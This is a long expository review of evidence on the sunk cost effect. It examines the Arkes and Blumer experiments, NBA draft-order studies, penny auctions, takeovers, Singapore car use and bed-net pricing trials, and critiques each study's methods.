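# The Sunk Cost Effect in Real Decisions: Field Evidence and Replications

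## What the sunk cost effect is, and the 1985 experiments behind it

A sunk cost is a past outlay of money, time or effort that no present choice can recover. According to standard economic theory, people should ignore sunk costs when deciding what to do next, because their choice can affect only future costs and benefits. Yet many people seem to sit through a bad film because they bought the ticket, or stay in a miserable job because they spent a year training for it. This is the sunk cost effect, a change in behaviour caused by the existence or size of a sunk cost. Much of the evidence for it comes from vignettes, in which people say what they would do in an imagined situation, with nothing at stake. Studies of real choices have given mixed results. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) lists work that found the effect in business, consumption, professional sport and auctions, and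 four studies that found no sign of it.

The standard example comes from the economist Richard Thaler. In the version published by Chicago Booth, his business school, Thaler and a friend had free tickets to a basketball game in Buffalo, normally a 75-minute drive away, but stayed home because of a snowstorm. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid full price for the tickets. The only difference would have been the money already spent, since the storm, the drive and the game would have been the same.

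Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) define the effect formally in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*. Suppose a person chooses between X and Y after sinking resources r into X. In the snowstorm story, X is the drive to Buffalo, Y is an evening at home and r is the price of the ticket. Let P(r) be the probability that the person chooses X after sinking r. The person shows the sunk cost effect if P(r) > P(0) for a positive r, provided that r does not itself change what X or Y is worth to them. Someone who has put years into the violin probably enjoys playing it more as a result and keeps playing for that reason, which is not a sunk cost effect. A proper test therefore needs people who face the same options from now on and differ only in how much they have already sunk.

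A sunk cost effect need not be a mistake. It is a sunk cost fallacy only when it leaves the person worse off by their own aims, with no good reason behind it. Ronayne and colleagues call it a fallacy when the person wrongly believes that X is the better option. A manager who finishes a doomed project because she would lose her job if she dropped it shows the effect, but she may be serving her own interests.

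Sunk costs can affect both usage and continuation decisions. In a usage decision, people choose how much to use something they have already paid for, such as a season ticket or a car. In a continuation decision, they choose whether to keep investing in a project, a person or a bid. Domeier, Sachse and Schäfer (2018), in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, call these "utilization" decisions, such as whether to use a theatre ticket that clashes with a dinner invitation, and "progress" decisions, such as those about the supersonic airliner Concorde. When people put more into a failing course of action because of an earlier commitment to it, researchers call this escalation of commitment. Usage and continuation need different tests because more spending might still rescue a project, whereas going to the theatre cannot recover the price of the ticket.

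### The ski trips

The classic paper, *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* by the Ohio University psychologists Arkes and Blumer (1985), reported ten experiments, nine of them questionnaires for college students. In the first, students imagined that they had spent $100 on a weekend ski trip to Michigan and later $50 on one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more. They then found that the trips fell on the same weekend, with no refunds and no time to sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose Michigan and 28 chose Wisconsin (46 per cent, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 62 per cent). Economic theory predicts that everyone would choose Wisconsin. Arkes and Blumer attributed the difference to the larger sum already spent on the Michigan trip.

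Everyone in that experiment had paid for both trips, though, so it can't be used to estimate P(0). The benchmark of 100 per cent is also demanding, because any student who misread the question, or did not believe that a $50 trip could be better than a $100 one, is counted as evidence for the effect.

Arkes and Blumer came close to running the missing comparison in Experiment 9, where a radio station gives the respondent a free trip to either Michigan or Wisconsin. The respondent again expects to prefer Wisconsin, and learns from a travel agent that the Michigan trip is worth $100 and the Wisconsin trip $50. Although nobody had spent their own money, 44 of 86 students (51 per cent) chose Michigan, compared with 54 per cent of those who had paid. Arkes and Blumer treated this as a test of whether personal involvement strengthens the effect, and reported no significant difference. But the result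 seems to undermine the sunk cost reading itself, because students chose Michigan about as often without a sunk cost. The obvious alternative explanation is that the higher price may have made the Michigan trip sound better. With samples this small, the true difference could lie anywhere from about 13 points against the sunk cost reading to 19 points in its favour. The comparison does not refute the effect, but it makes the ski question very poor evidence for it.

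In Experiment 10, Arkes and Blumer gave the original question, in which both trips were already paid for, to three new groups. One was a group of 61 economics students who had covered sunk costs that term in their textbook and lectures, and who got the questionnaire from their own economics professor. Twenty of them chose the Michigan trip, as did 19 of the 59 psychology students who had taken economics before and 22 of the 61 who had not. Arkes and Blumer concluded that general instruction in economics does not lessen the effect.

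All three figures are strikingly low. Together, only 61 of 181 students (34 per cent) chose Michigan, compared with 54 per cent in the original experiment. A simple comparison of proportions gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the drop. The combined share is also smaller than when both trips were free, whereas a sunk cost effect would make it larger. The students were not randomly assigned between these experiments, so the difference is not evidence of a reverse effect, but the results give little support to the original effect either.

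### The plane that radar cannot see

Experiment 3 compared students who had already spent money on an imaginary project with students who had not. The first group imagined being president of an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 per cent complete, another firm started selling one that was faster and far more economical. Of these 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last tenth of the money. The other students were told about the same rival plane but had spent nothing on building their own. An employee suggested using the last $1 million of their research funds to build one, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

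Some of the large gap between 85 and 17 per cent may well come from the money already spent, but the two groups were not looking at the same options. The first group could spend $1 million to complete a $10 million plane, while the second could spend it on a $1 million plane, which sounds like a worse product. Arkes and Blumer saw the problem and ran Experiment 5, in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and the answers were the same as before.

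| Version | Already spent | Still to spend | Total cost of the plane | Would spend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish (Experiment 3) | $9 million | $1 million | $10 million | 41 of 48 |
| Start (Experiment 3) | nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 10 of 60 |
| Start (Experiment 5) | nothing | $10 million | $10 million | 10 of 60 |

The change makes the planes equal but creates a new mismatch, because the starters must now spend ten times as much as the finishers to get the same plane. No version described a company that had got the first nine-tenths of the plane for nothing and could finish it for $1 million, which is the case the definition requires.

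Respondents may also take the earlier spending as evidence about a project's prospects. In *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1998) point out that it is natural to suppose that a firm which has invested heavily has grounds for optimism. The results of Experiment 4 are consistent with this. Students told that the plane was nearly finished put its chance of financial success at 41 per cent on average, compared with 34 per cent among those told that work had not started. Arkes and Blumer call the higher figure inflated, and leave open whether it encourages people to continue, follows from the decision to continue, or both. It could equally be a reasonable estimate, given that somebody had thought the project worth $9 million. Camerer and Weber would prefer to give both cases to the same person, with an instruction to infer nothing about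 benefits from past investment. In 1998 they knew of no experiment that had done so.

The pattern held when students judged a company in the third person. In Experiment 8, 37 of 58 students said "Acme Airline" should finish its plane, and 2 of 37 in another group said it should start one. The students asked about finishing were significantly less willing to do so than those who imagined running the company. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* (Białek and Biesiada, 2025) found that people's answers to one vignette correlate only weakly with their answers to the next, which makes it doubtful how far any of these vignettes measure a single tendency.

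### Waste

Arkes and Blumer think that people take sunk costs into account because they do not want to appear wasteful. Stopping would mean admitting that the earlier money was wasted. They quote two US senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project, on these grounds in 1981. One said that ending it would be "a serious waste of funds already invested".

Experiment 6 tests the idea with two identical TV dinners, one bought on sale for $3 and the other at the full price of $5. A guest cancels, and the respondent must eat one dinner and throw the other away. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 one. This result is much easier to interpret than the ski trip result, because the dinners are identical and students could not take the higher price as a sign of better quality. The students who chose the $5 dinner showed a sunk cost effect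 but did not commit the fallacy, because their choice left them no worse off.

Fear of waste can also discourage spending. In Experiment 7, a bankrupt competitor offers the owner of a printing company an excellent press for $10,000. Of students who had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 would buy it. Of those who had just spent the same sum on a new press, only 43 of 81 would, though the offered press was better than their current one by the same proportion in both cases. In a later scenario by Arkes, described in *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, the money stays the same and only the waste varies. A company can finish a losing tent project or abandon it and sell the materials for $5,000. When the buyer would take the materials as scrap, 88 per cent chose to finish, compared with 66 per cent when the buyer was a roofer who could use them.

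Thaler had already offered a more formal account, which Arkes and Blumer adopt alongside their own. It rests on prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Suppose that losing x dollars hurts by the square root of x, that the storm is as bad as losing $16, which hurts by 4, and that the game gives 4 units of pleasure. With a free ticket, going and staying at home both come to zero. If the ticket cost $9, staying at home leaves a loss that hurts by 3, for a total of −3. Going brings 4 units of pleasure against a combined loss of $25, which hurts by 5, for a total of −1. The person who paid therefore goes to the game, because going is now better than staying at home.

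The arithmetic works only if people count the ticket and the storm together. This is called mental accounting: people keep a separate tally for each purchase and want to close it without a loss. Camerer and Weber note that the explanation fails if a person resets the reference point after spending the money, because the money no longer counts as a loss.

### The theatre tickets

Only Experiment 2 involved real money. Arkes and Blumer varied the price of season tickets to the Ohio University Theater for 1982–83. The first 60 people who asked for one at the window got it, in an order that chance had fixed beforehand, at the normal $15, at $2 off or at $7 off. The seller told those with a discount that it was part of a promotion by the theatre department. Six people were buying as couples and would have decided together whether to go, so the researchers left them out. That made groups of 18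 at full price, 19 with $2 off and 17 with $7 off. After each performance the researchers collected the colour-coded stubs. (Each package included two spare tickets for guests, so tickets used may not be quite the same as plays attended.)

Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, the $2 group 3.32 and the $7 group 3.29. Over the last five, the averages were 2.28, 1.84 and 2.18, with no significant differences. Arkes and Blumer concluded that the effect lasted six months after the purchase and then disappeared.

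The statistical evidence is weak for a result that is relied on so heavily. The main analysis tested for effects of the discount, the half of the season, and their interaction. It found only that people used fewer tickets in the second half. The discount had no significant overall effect, and the gap between the price groups did not change significantly from one half to the other, so the data give little support to the idea that the discount had an effect that later faded.

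The remaining evidence is two comparisons within the first half: t = 1.79 for full price against $2 off, and t = 1.83 for full price against $7 off. Both pass the 5 per cent threshold only in a one-tailed test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. With the 51 degrees of freedom of the main analysis, the two-tailed p-values are about 0.08 and 0.07. Both comparisons also use the same 18 full-price buyers, so they are not independent. In the paper's favour, Arkes and Blumer had predicted the direction, and the estimated difference is not small, at about 0.8 of a ticket or 0.6 of a standard deviation (SD, a measure of how widely results vary). But a 95 per cent interval around the first difference runs from just below zero to about 1.7 tickets, so the result is only suggestive.

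The pattern across prices is also odd. The groups given $2 and $7 discounts used almost the same number of tickets in the first half, and the $7 group used slightly more in the second half. If the amount sunk drives attendance, one would expect the $7 discount, which cut the sunk cost nearly in half to $8, to lower attendance more than the $2 discount.

### What else could produce the same behaviour

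The theatre study has weak numbers but a good design, mainly because it rules out selection. A high price leaves only the keenest buyers, who would have used what they bought more anyway, so comparing people who paid more with people who paid less proves very little. In the theatre study, everyone had asked for a season ticket before hearing of any discount, and the discounts went to buyers at random.

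Income effects are a smaller concern. People who received a discount had more money left over and might have spent it on other evenings out. Arkes and Blumer answer that $2 comes to about six cents a week over the season, which is probably too little to have kept anyone away from a play. That argument would not work for purchases as large as a house or a car, or for very poor buyers.

A price signal is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Buyers can infer something about quality from a price, which gives them a sound reason to act differently. Camerer and Weber suggest, while admitting that the point is "picky", that people who got a discount may have concluded that the plays were not very good. That would also fit the flat pattern across discount sizes, if any discount looked like a bad sign. They propose telling every buyer that some people are getting discounts, so that all of them have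 the same information whatever they pay.

When people continue a project, the main alternative explanation to the sunk cost effect is that they have good reason to expect future benefit. Someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting if the bus is now more likely to come soon. Camerer and Weber give an example loosely based on the film *Titanic*. A studio budgets $150 million for a film that it expects to take $200 million. Partway through, it has spent $200 million and needs another $85 million to finish, and half a film is worth nothing. If the studio stops, it loses $200 million. If it finishes, it will have spent $285 million to earn $200 million, a loss of $85 million. Finishing is the correct decision, even though it looks from outside like throwing good money after bad. The studio's mistake was the original budget.

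Continuing a project can also be worthwhile for what it teaches. In another of Camerer and Weber's examples, a restaurant chain renovates one dining room, and the cost grows beyond what that restaurant could earn back. Finishing may still pay, because the result will show whether to renovate the others. Managers may also have a personal interest in continuing. A manager who abandons a project more or less announces that it was a bad choice, while one who carries on keeps some hope that it will succeed before the board adds up the costs. The manager may lose nothing by this even though the firm does, so evidence that an organisation persisted too long does not show that anyone in it reasoned badly.

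## Whether organisations stick with costly choices: basketball draft picks and other cases

Evidence from organisations is harder to get than answers to questionnaires. In 1998 Camerer and Weber knew of only four field studies, apart from studies of single cases, that seemed to show harmful escalation. In one, banks' write-offs of bad loans were correlated with changes of management. In another, supervisors' ratings of employees depended on whether the supervisors had hired them. In a third, entrepreneurs who had founded their businesses invested more than those who had bought theirs. All three results fit a sunk cost effect, but they would also appear if people held different opinions and were slow to change them. A banker who approved a loan presumably had a higher opinion of the borrower than a successor does. The fourth study was about professional basketball, where each player's performance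 and playing time are public.

### The draft

New players enter the National Basketball Association (NBA), North America's professional league, through an annual draft. Teams take turns to choose, normally with one pick each per round, and those with the worst records tend to choose first. A team that uses an early pick gives up every other player still available. It also pays more, because a new player's salary depends closely on his position in the draft. According to *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013), the first player chosen in 2013 earned at least $4.4 million in his first year, and the last player chosen in the first round earned about $1 million. The team cannot recover the pick or the salary, except through what it might get for the player in a trade.

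Draft order can therefore serve as a measure of sunk cost. But it is far from random, because teams first pick the players they expect to be best. In all the basketball studies, it is hard to separate the effect of what a team spent on a player from the effect of how good it thought he was.

In *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, Staw and Hoang (1995) studied players from the first two rounds of the 1980 to 1986 drafts who had lasted at least two seasons. They combined each player's statistics from the previous season into measures of scoring, toughness (such as rebounds and blocked shots) and quickness (assists and steals). They estimated how a player's minutes on court depended on his draft number, controlling for those measures, his position, injuries, trades and the team's record.

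Leeds and colleagues report that each place earlier in the draft brought a player 22.8 extra minutes in his second season and 13.8 in his fifth. Between pick 1 and pick 29, the gap comes to about 638 minutes in the second season (28 × 22.8), or nearly eight minutes a game over 82 games, and 386 minutes in the fifth. Few players are on court for more than 3,000 minutes a season, so these are large differences between players with similar statistics. Teams were also less likely to trade their early picks, and early picks stayed in the league longer.

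Staw and Hoang recognised that a team might have good reason to expect more from an early pick than his statistics suggested. They checked whether draft number predicted a player's performance after allowing for how he had played the previous season. It did in the second and third years but not in the fourth and fifth, yet early picks kept getting extra minutes through the fifth. They concluded that useful information in the draft could not fully explain the extra minutes. They also thought it unlikely that teams played early picks to please the fans, because a college reputation fades quickly if a player does badly as a professional.

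The results for trades and survival are harder to interpret. Some of these players may have had guaranteed contracts, which a team must pay even if it releases the player. Keeping him then adds little to the team's spending, though he takes up a place on the roster.

### What the team knew and what it paid

Camerer and Weber expected the draft effect to disappear under closer examination because basketball lacks most of the conditions that encourage escalation elsewhere. Everyone can watch a player's performance night after night. Owners work closely with the few people who choose players, so mistakes are hard to hide. And giving a player more minutes does not recover the pick used to draft him.

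They began by repeating the original analysis on 229 players from the 1986 to 1991 drafts. The result held up well: each place in the draft was worth 22 minutes in the second year, falling to 11 in the fifth, and the effect was significant throughout. They then added controls for several ordinary reasons why an early pick might play more:

- **Back-up players.** Bad teams choose early and have weaker alternatives, so their picks may play simply because nobody better is on the bench. Camerer and Weber built a composite substitute for each player from the team-mates who would probably have replaced him.
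- **Scouts' opinions.** A television analyst, Don Leventhal, ranked the available players by quality before each draft. His ranking had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual order.
- **Draft round.** First-round picks were more likely to have guaranteed contracts. Since the team would pay such a player anyway, it had a financial reason to use him before someone it could release for nothing.
- **Trades.** If a team plays someone because it spent an early pick on him, his draft number should matter less once he has moved to another team.

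Of these, only the back-ups' scoring record ever predicted minutes significantly. With the controls added, the draft effect was no smaller overall, but it faded faster and was insignificant by the fifth year. Camerer and Weber found no reliable sign that draft number mattered less after a player changed teams, which counts mildly against escalation. With so few players, though, they could easily have missed such a change. Popularity also remained a possible explanation. They had hoped to measure it with trading card prices, but after 1990 these barely varied except for a few superstars, and the league did not release its counts of fans' All-Star votes.

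Camerer and Weber next replaced the previous season's scores with ten statistics from the current season. Each place in the draft was now worth more than 25 minutes of playing time in each of the first three years, but very little in the fourth and fifth. Yet draft number still helped to predict performance in the fourth year. Staw and Hoang had found the reverse, that draft number continued to affect playing time after it had stopped predicting performance. Camerer and Weber say that if they had stopped there, one could have concluded that there was no irrational escalation.

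They went on because draft number might be doing two jobs in the same season, telling the team something true about the player and also tying the team to him. To separate the two, they used a two-stage method. In simplified form, with D for draft number, the equations are:

Performance = effect of past performance + effect of other controls + a × D

Minutes = effect of *predicted* performance + effect of other controls + b × D

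The first equation predicts each of the ten statistics for the current season. Because it includes D, the predictions already reflect any information draft order gives about ability. The second equation uses these predictions to explain playing time. If teams use draft order only to predict performance, b should be zero. The method assumes that a player's past statistics affect his minutes only as evidence of his current performance, so a coach who rewards past form for its own sake would distort the result.

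Each place earlier in the draft was worth an estimated 14 more minutes of playing time in the second season, falling to 2 in the fifth. The effect was roughly half the size of the original estimate and was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons. Between picks 1 and 29, the difference amounts to 392 minutes in the second season, or just under five minutes a game, and to less than one minute a game by the fifth.

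Camerer and Weber take this as evidence of irrational escalation, but they admit that its source is unclear. Their method assumes that teams correctly understand how well draft order predicts future performance. Teams may instead change their minds too slowly when a player disappoints, or start out too optimistic about whoever they choose. Another possibility is a version of the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overvalues an item is the most likely to buy it. The team that most overrates a player is the most likely to draft him, and may then overplay him until it learns better. None of these mistakes is a sunk cost effect, because a team that overrated a player would play him too much even if it had got him for nothing.

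### A line in the draft

A better test would compare players of similar promise who had cost their teams very different amounts. A 1995 labour agreement created something close to this by giving every first-round pick a three-year guaranteed contract on a fixed pay scale. Second-round picks still had to negotiate, typically for two years at much lower pay and often with no guarantee. The last player picked in the first round and the first picked in the second are probably about equally promising, but the first-round player's team has committed far more money to him.

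Leeds and colleagues used this line as the cut-off in a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cut-off to find the effect of crossing it. They also tested the cut-off at the end of the "lottery", the early picks that go to teams that missed the play-offs. Lottery picks attract more publicity, but the last of them costs only about 5 per cent more than the next player, so an effect there would suggest that teams' commitment was more psychological than financial.

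Leeds and colleagues studied 409 players from the 1995 to 2005 drafts in their first five years. They measured playing time as a share of the minutes each player could have played, excluding games he missed through injury or suspension. Their controls included an estimate of how many wins he contributed per 48 minutes played. The table gives their estimates for players within ten picks of each line, in percentage points of available playing time. The brackets show approximate 95 per cent intervals calculated from their t-statistics.

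| Year in the league | Effect of being a lottery pick | Effect of being a first-round pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 (−10 to 9) | 7 (−5 to 19) |
| 2 | −9 (−19 to 1) | 2 (−10 to 13) |
| 3 | −7 (−18 to 3) | −11 (−24 to 3) |
| 4 | 4 (−6 to 13) | −5 (−21 to 11) |
| 5 | −6 (−16 to 4) | −10 (−27 to 6) |

The estimates show no sign that teams favour players on the expensive side of either line, and seven of the ten point the other way. Leeds and colleagues conclude that standard economic theory explains the teams' behaviour better than behavioural economics does, which seems too strong because the intervals are very wide. One percentage point is about 39 minutes over a full season, so the second-year result at the first-round line is compatible with an advantage of more than 500 minutes. The intervals at the lottery line are somewhat narrower, but the difference in money there is tiny.

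The test also can detect only a jump in playing time between rounds. If each earlier place in the draft adds ten minutes of playing time, as in a smooth version of the effect that Staw and Hoang reported, then crossing the line between rounds also adds ten minutes, so there is no jump. Leeds and colleagues report that the smooth effect was significant in "only about half the specifications". That is far more than would be expected by chance if draft order made no difference, though the specifications share much of their data and are not separate tests.

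Selection also complicates comparisons across the line between the first and second rounds. About half of second-round picks never play, so those who do are probably better than the average second-round pick, perhaps in ways that statistics miss. This would raise their minutes and could hide a sunk cost effect. Leeds and colleagues reply that measured performance changes smoothly across the line, and that they are interested only in players who made a team. But sunk costs might influence who makes a team. They also excluded anyone who never played 500 minutes in a season, so they selected players partly on playing time, the outcome they wanted to explain.

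A later study by the economists Alexander Hinton and Yiguo Sun used salary instead of draft order. According to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019), it followed 465 players from 2013/14 to 2016/17 and found that higher-paid players got 42 to 48 seconds more per game than equally good players on less than half their salary. That is about an hour over a full season, far less than the gaps in the early studies. Hinton and Sun controlled for team-mates' performance and for unmeasured traits such as popularity and leadership. But a team that expects a player to improve has reason to pay him more and play him more, so the team's beliefs about the player, rather than sunk costs, could still explain the result.

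### Penny auctions

Auctions let researchers watch the same person make the same decision after spending different amounts. In *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, Augenblick (2015) studied Swoopo, a website that charged people for every bid, usually 75 cents in the United States. Each bid also raised the item's price by a small fixed amount, often 15 cents and sometimes zero, and added a little time to a countdown clock. The last bidder before the clock ran out won the item and paid the final price, while everyone else got nothing for their bid fees.

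Each bid buys a chance of winning the item. If bidders are risk-neutral and make no mistakes, that chance should be worth what the bid costs, so the probability that the auction ends after a given bid should be c/(v − tk), where c is the cost of a bid, v the value of the item, t the number of bids so far and k the price rise per bid. For a $75 item with $0.75 bids and no price rises, that is 1 in 100 after every bid. Augenblick then supposes that people act as if the item becomes more valuable to them as they spend more on bids, which should make them less and less willing to stop. People who enjoy winning or gambling would also bid too often, but in an auction with no price rises their willingness to bid should stay the same throughout.

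Across about 166,000 auctions, Swoopo took in roughly 50 per cent more than the items were worth. In most auctions, the chance of ending started close to the predicted level, then fell further below it as the auction went on. In the late stages, a 75-cent bid had an expected return of only 18 to 24 cents.

Augenblick used more detailed records of 13 million bids to compare each person's behaviour across auctions. When someone's spending in an auction doubled, the chance that they left after a given bid fell by about 1.9 percentage points. A proportional increase in money already spent had about 95 per cent as much influence as the same proportional increase in the item's value. Where the site did not allow automatic bidding, the figure was 50 per cent, which is probably the better guide to active decisions. Money spent in other recent auctions hardly mattered, which fits with mental accounting.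 The effect weakened with experience and was close to zero among people who had placed tens of thousands of bids.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned the sunk costs at random. Comparing people with themselves removes lasting differences between keen and casual bidders, but someone who wants a camera more on Tuesday than on Friday would both spend more and be slower to give up on Tuesday. Augenblick acknowledges the problem and suggests that an experimenter could solve it by rejecting some bids at random or setting a random charge after each bid.

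### Company takeovers

Selection is also a problem when one company buys another, because a buyer that agreed to a high price probably expected more from the business. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by using price changes after the agreement. In some takeovers the buyer promises a fixed number of its own shares, and the deal closes about 105 days later on average. Suppose a buyer promises a million shares worth $100 each. If the stock market rises by 8.5 per cent before the deal closes, and the buyer's shares rise with it, the purchase costs $108.5 million instead of $100 million. Guenzel used only market-wide movements, because the buyer's own share price might also reflect news about the deal.

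The sample contained 279 takeovers in which the buyer later sold off the whole business, and similar ones in which it did not. An increase from the lower to the upper quartile of these market movements, a gap of 8.5 percentage points, reduced the rate of sell-offs by 8 to 9 per cent, for example from five in every hundred businesses a year to about 4.6.

A rising market might also make the acquired business more valuable, which would be a sound reason to keep it. Guenzel tested this with deals that fixed the price in dollars and adjusted the number of shares, so that a market rise before closing could affect the business in the same way but did not change the price. In those deals, market movements before closing did not predict later sell-offs. In the main sample, market movements after closing did not predict them either. Fixed-dollar deals were less common, so the first test is probably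 less precise, but together the two tests make it hard to explain the result by general market conditions.

The effect shrank by 30 to 50 per cent after the chief executive who had made the deal left. This suggests much of it came from that person rather than from the company's circumstances. Chief executives might still be protecting their careers, or responding to board members who dwell on the price. Guenzel found no sign that younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, drove the result. This weakens the career explanation but doesn't rule it out.

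The data show less clearly how much the delay cost. Guenzel lacked detailed figures for each business's cash flow and eventual sale price, so the evidence that holding on was a mistake is indirect. It rests partly on an estimate of when buyers would have sold if the purchase had not become more expensive. Between that date and the announcement of the actual sale, the buyers' companies performed poorly, especially when the business made up a large part of the firm.

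## Whether people use a thing more because they paid more for it

A sunk cost effect is simpler to look for in usage decisions than in draft picks or takeovers, because using a thing more cannot recover its price. Selection is still a problem, since people who pay more for a thing may also want it more. The 1985 theatre study avoided this by giving discounts at random, but it had only 54 buyers. Later studies have looked at much larger purchases or at many more people.

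### Cars in Singapore

Ho, Png and Reza (2017), in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*, studied 8,264 cars of one mid-market brand sold in Singapore between 2000 and 2013. The dealer recorded the odometer reading at each service. Using readings from 45,195 visits, the researchers calculated how far each car was driven per month between services. The average was 1,545 km a month, and the average price of a car was S$177,000 (about US$115,000).

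Cars cost so much there because the government limits their number with two charges. The Additional Registration Fee is a tax in proportion to the import price, and averaged S$47,000 in the sample. The certificate of entitlement is a ten-year permit for the car, which the government auctions twice a month, and averaged S$27,000. An owner who deregisters the car early gets part of each charge back, but never all of it. The refund is at most 80 per cent of the certificate in the first two years, and at most 75 per cent of the fee in the first five. The buyer therefore loses 20 per cent of one and 25 per cent of the other on the day of purchase:

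0.20 × S$27,000 + 0.25 × S$47,000 = S$5,400 + S$11,750 = S$17,150

This sunk cost ranged from about S$9,000 to S$32,000, depending on the model and on when the buyer bought it.

Ho and colleagues assume that the lost money weighs on the driver every month until a mental account closes, and that each kilometre driven makes it weigh a little less. A kilometre in the first month brings relief in all the months that remain, while a kilometre in the last month brings relief only once. A driver who looks ahead will therefore do most of the extra driving early. Let S be the sunk cost, t the age of the car in months and T the month when the account closes. The effect of S on monthly driving is then

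−λ4(T − t + 1)

where λ4 describes how driving changes the burden of the sunk cost. If λ4 is zero, sunk costs make no difference. If it is positive, people who lost more money drive less at first, to stretch out their use of the car. If it is negative, they drive more, and the extra driving shrinks steadily until the account closes.

The idea of a fading effect had some earlier support. Ho and colleagues cite Gourville and Soman (1998), who found that members of an athletic club came most often in the month when they paid their half-yearly instalment, and less often as the months went by. (The bill may simply have reminded them that they were members.)

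In the Singapore data, a mental account lasting 48 months fitted best. The estimate of λ4 was −0.177, with S in millions of dollars and driving in thousands of kilometres. At that estimate, an extra S$10,000 of sunk cost means 85 km more driving in the first month and less than 2 km more in the 48th, with an average increase of 43 km a month. A 1 per cent increase in sunk cost goes with 0.048 per cent more driving (standard error 0.016).

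Between January 2009 and January 2013, the average sunk cost rose by S$13,038, from S$11,278 to S$24,316. Ho and colleagues associate this rise with 86 km more driving a month, or 5.6 per cent. That seems too high, since their own equation gives about 57 km, or just under 4 per cent. The figures differ because they calculated the elasticity at the sample's average sunk cost of S$17,154, then applied it to a percentage rise from the much lower 2009 figure.

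### Whether selection could fade too

Selection alone could explain why cars with higher sunk costs are driven more, because expensive certificates tend to put off people who would drive very little. To separate this from a sunk cost effect, Ho and colleagues rely on the fact that the extra driving fades over time. They argue that keen drivers should drive more throughout, and that selection gives no obvious reason for their driving to fall faster. The study's main method uses only the changes in each car's driving between service intervals, which removes any lasting difference between owners. The estimate therefore depends on whether driving fell faster in cars with larger sunk costs.

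This argument fails if a buyer's keenness to drive is temporary. Someone who suddenly needs to drive a lot may buy at a price that puts other people off, then return to driving a normal amount a year or two later. Ho and colleagues tested for this and rejected it. They also rejected the idea that heavy early driving caused breakdowns and that the novelty wears off faster for people who pay more, although one novelty test gave mixed results. Their main equation includes petrol prices and congestion but not the general state of the economy. Economic growth helped push up certificate prices, so some buyers may have paid high prices in good years and driven less when conditions changed.

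Selection is also a bigger worry than one would expect from the sunk amounts, because only a fifth of the certificate's price is sunk. If certificates alone had raised the sunk cost by S$13,000, buyers would have had to pay about S$65,000 more up front.

Simpler regressions, which do not assume any mental account, give less precise results. The link between higher sunk costs and more driving was significant only at the 10 per cent level, though the faster decline in driving as the car aged was clearly significant. When Ho and colleagues separated the two charges, driving was related to the certificate but not to the registration fee. This does not fit the sunk cost explanation well, because the fee makes up about two-thirds of the lost money, and a dollar lost through either charge is worth the same. Certificate prices change with the date of purchase, as economic conditions do, whereas the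 fee depends heavily on the model. But the estimates for both charges are imprecise, and the difference between them could be due to chance or to buyers giving more attention to the certificate.

The elasticity stays between 0.048 and 0.065, and is always significant, when the mental account is assumed to last anywhere from 24 to 72 months. But in every version, Ho and colleagues assume that all owners close their accounts at the same age of car, and that the extra driving declines in a straight line. They have no separate evidence for either assumption.

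They also checked the result with 962 cars of the same brand in Hong Kong, where the government imposes no explicit sunk charge. Higher retail prices again went with more driving and a faster decline in driving over time. The elasticity was 0.099 (standard error 0.026), almost the same as for retail prices in Singapore. The effect was significant only for accounts of up to 36 months.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Owners can recover part of a retail price by selling the car, and the researchers had to estimate some of the Hong Kong prices from Singapore's wholesale costs. In the main Singapore analysis, the part of the price unrelated to the two charges had no significant effect. Ho and colleagues accept that, without random assignment, they cannot completely rule out an unobserved cause.

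### Surprise discounts

Random assignment is much easier with cheap goods, and public health economists had a practical reason to try it. If people use a product more because they paid for it, a charity might do better to charge a small price than to give the product away.

A two-step design can separate the sunk cost effect from selection. The seller first offers each household a random price, then gives a surprise discount to some of those who accept. Differences in use between people who accepted different offers show selection, while the sunk cost effect appears among people who accepted the same offer but paid different amounts, as long as the discount does not act as a price signal.

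Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro used this method in *Can Higher Prices Stimulate Product Use?* (2010), selling a chlorine solution for drinking water door to door in Zambia. They found strong selection but "no consistent evidence of sunk-cost effects". According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, buyers used 4 per cent more on average when the offer price was 10 per cent higher. That is an elasticity of 0.4, about eight times the one that Ho and colleagues attribute to sunk costs. Chlorine and cars are very different purchases, but the comparison shows how easily selection could obscure a sunk cost effect of that size.

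*Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (Cohen and Dupas, 2010) reports an experiment that varied the price of insecticide-treated bed nets for pregnant women at 16 clinics in Kenya, from nothing to 40 shillings ($0.60). Some women who had agreed to pay then entered a surprise lottery for a further discount, which could make the net free. The researchers visited a sample of the women at home a few months later and found that, among those in the lottery, the amount a woman had paid had no significant effect on whether she used the net. The price probably had little effect as a signal of quality, because most households knew that unsubsidised nets cost $4 to $6.

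The main weakness is the small number of buyers to compare. Uptake was 60 percentage points lower at 40 shillings than when the nets were free, and Cohen and Dupas warn that their estimates of use are imprecise.

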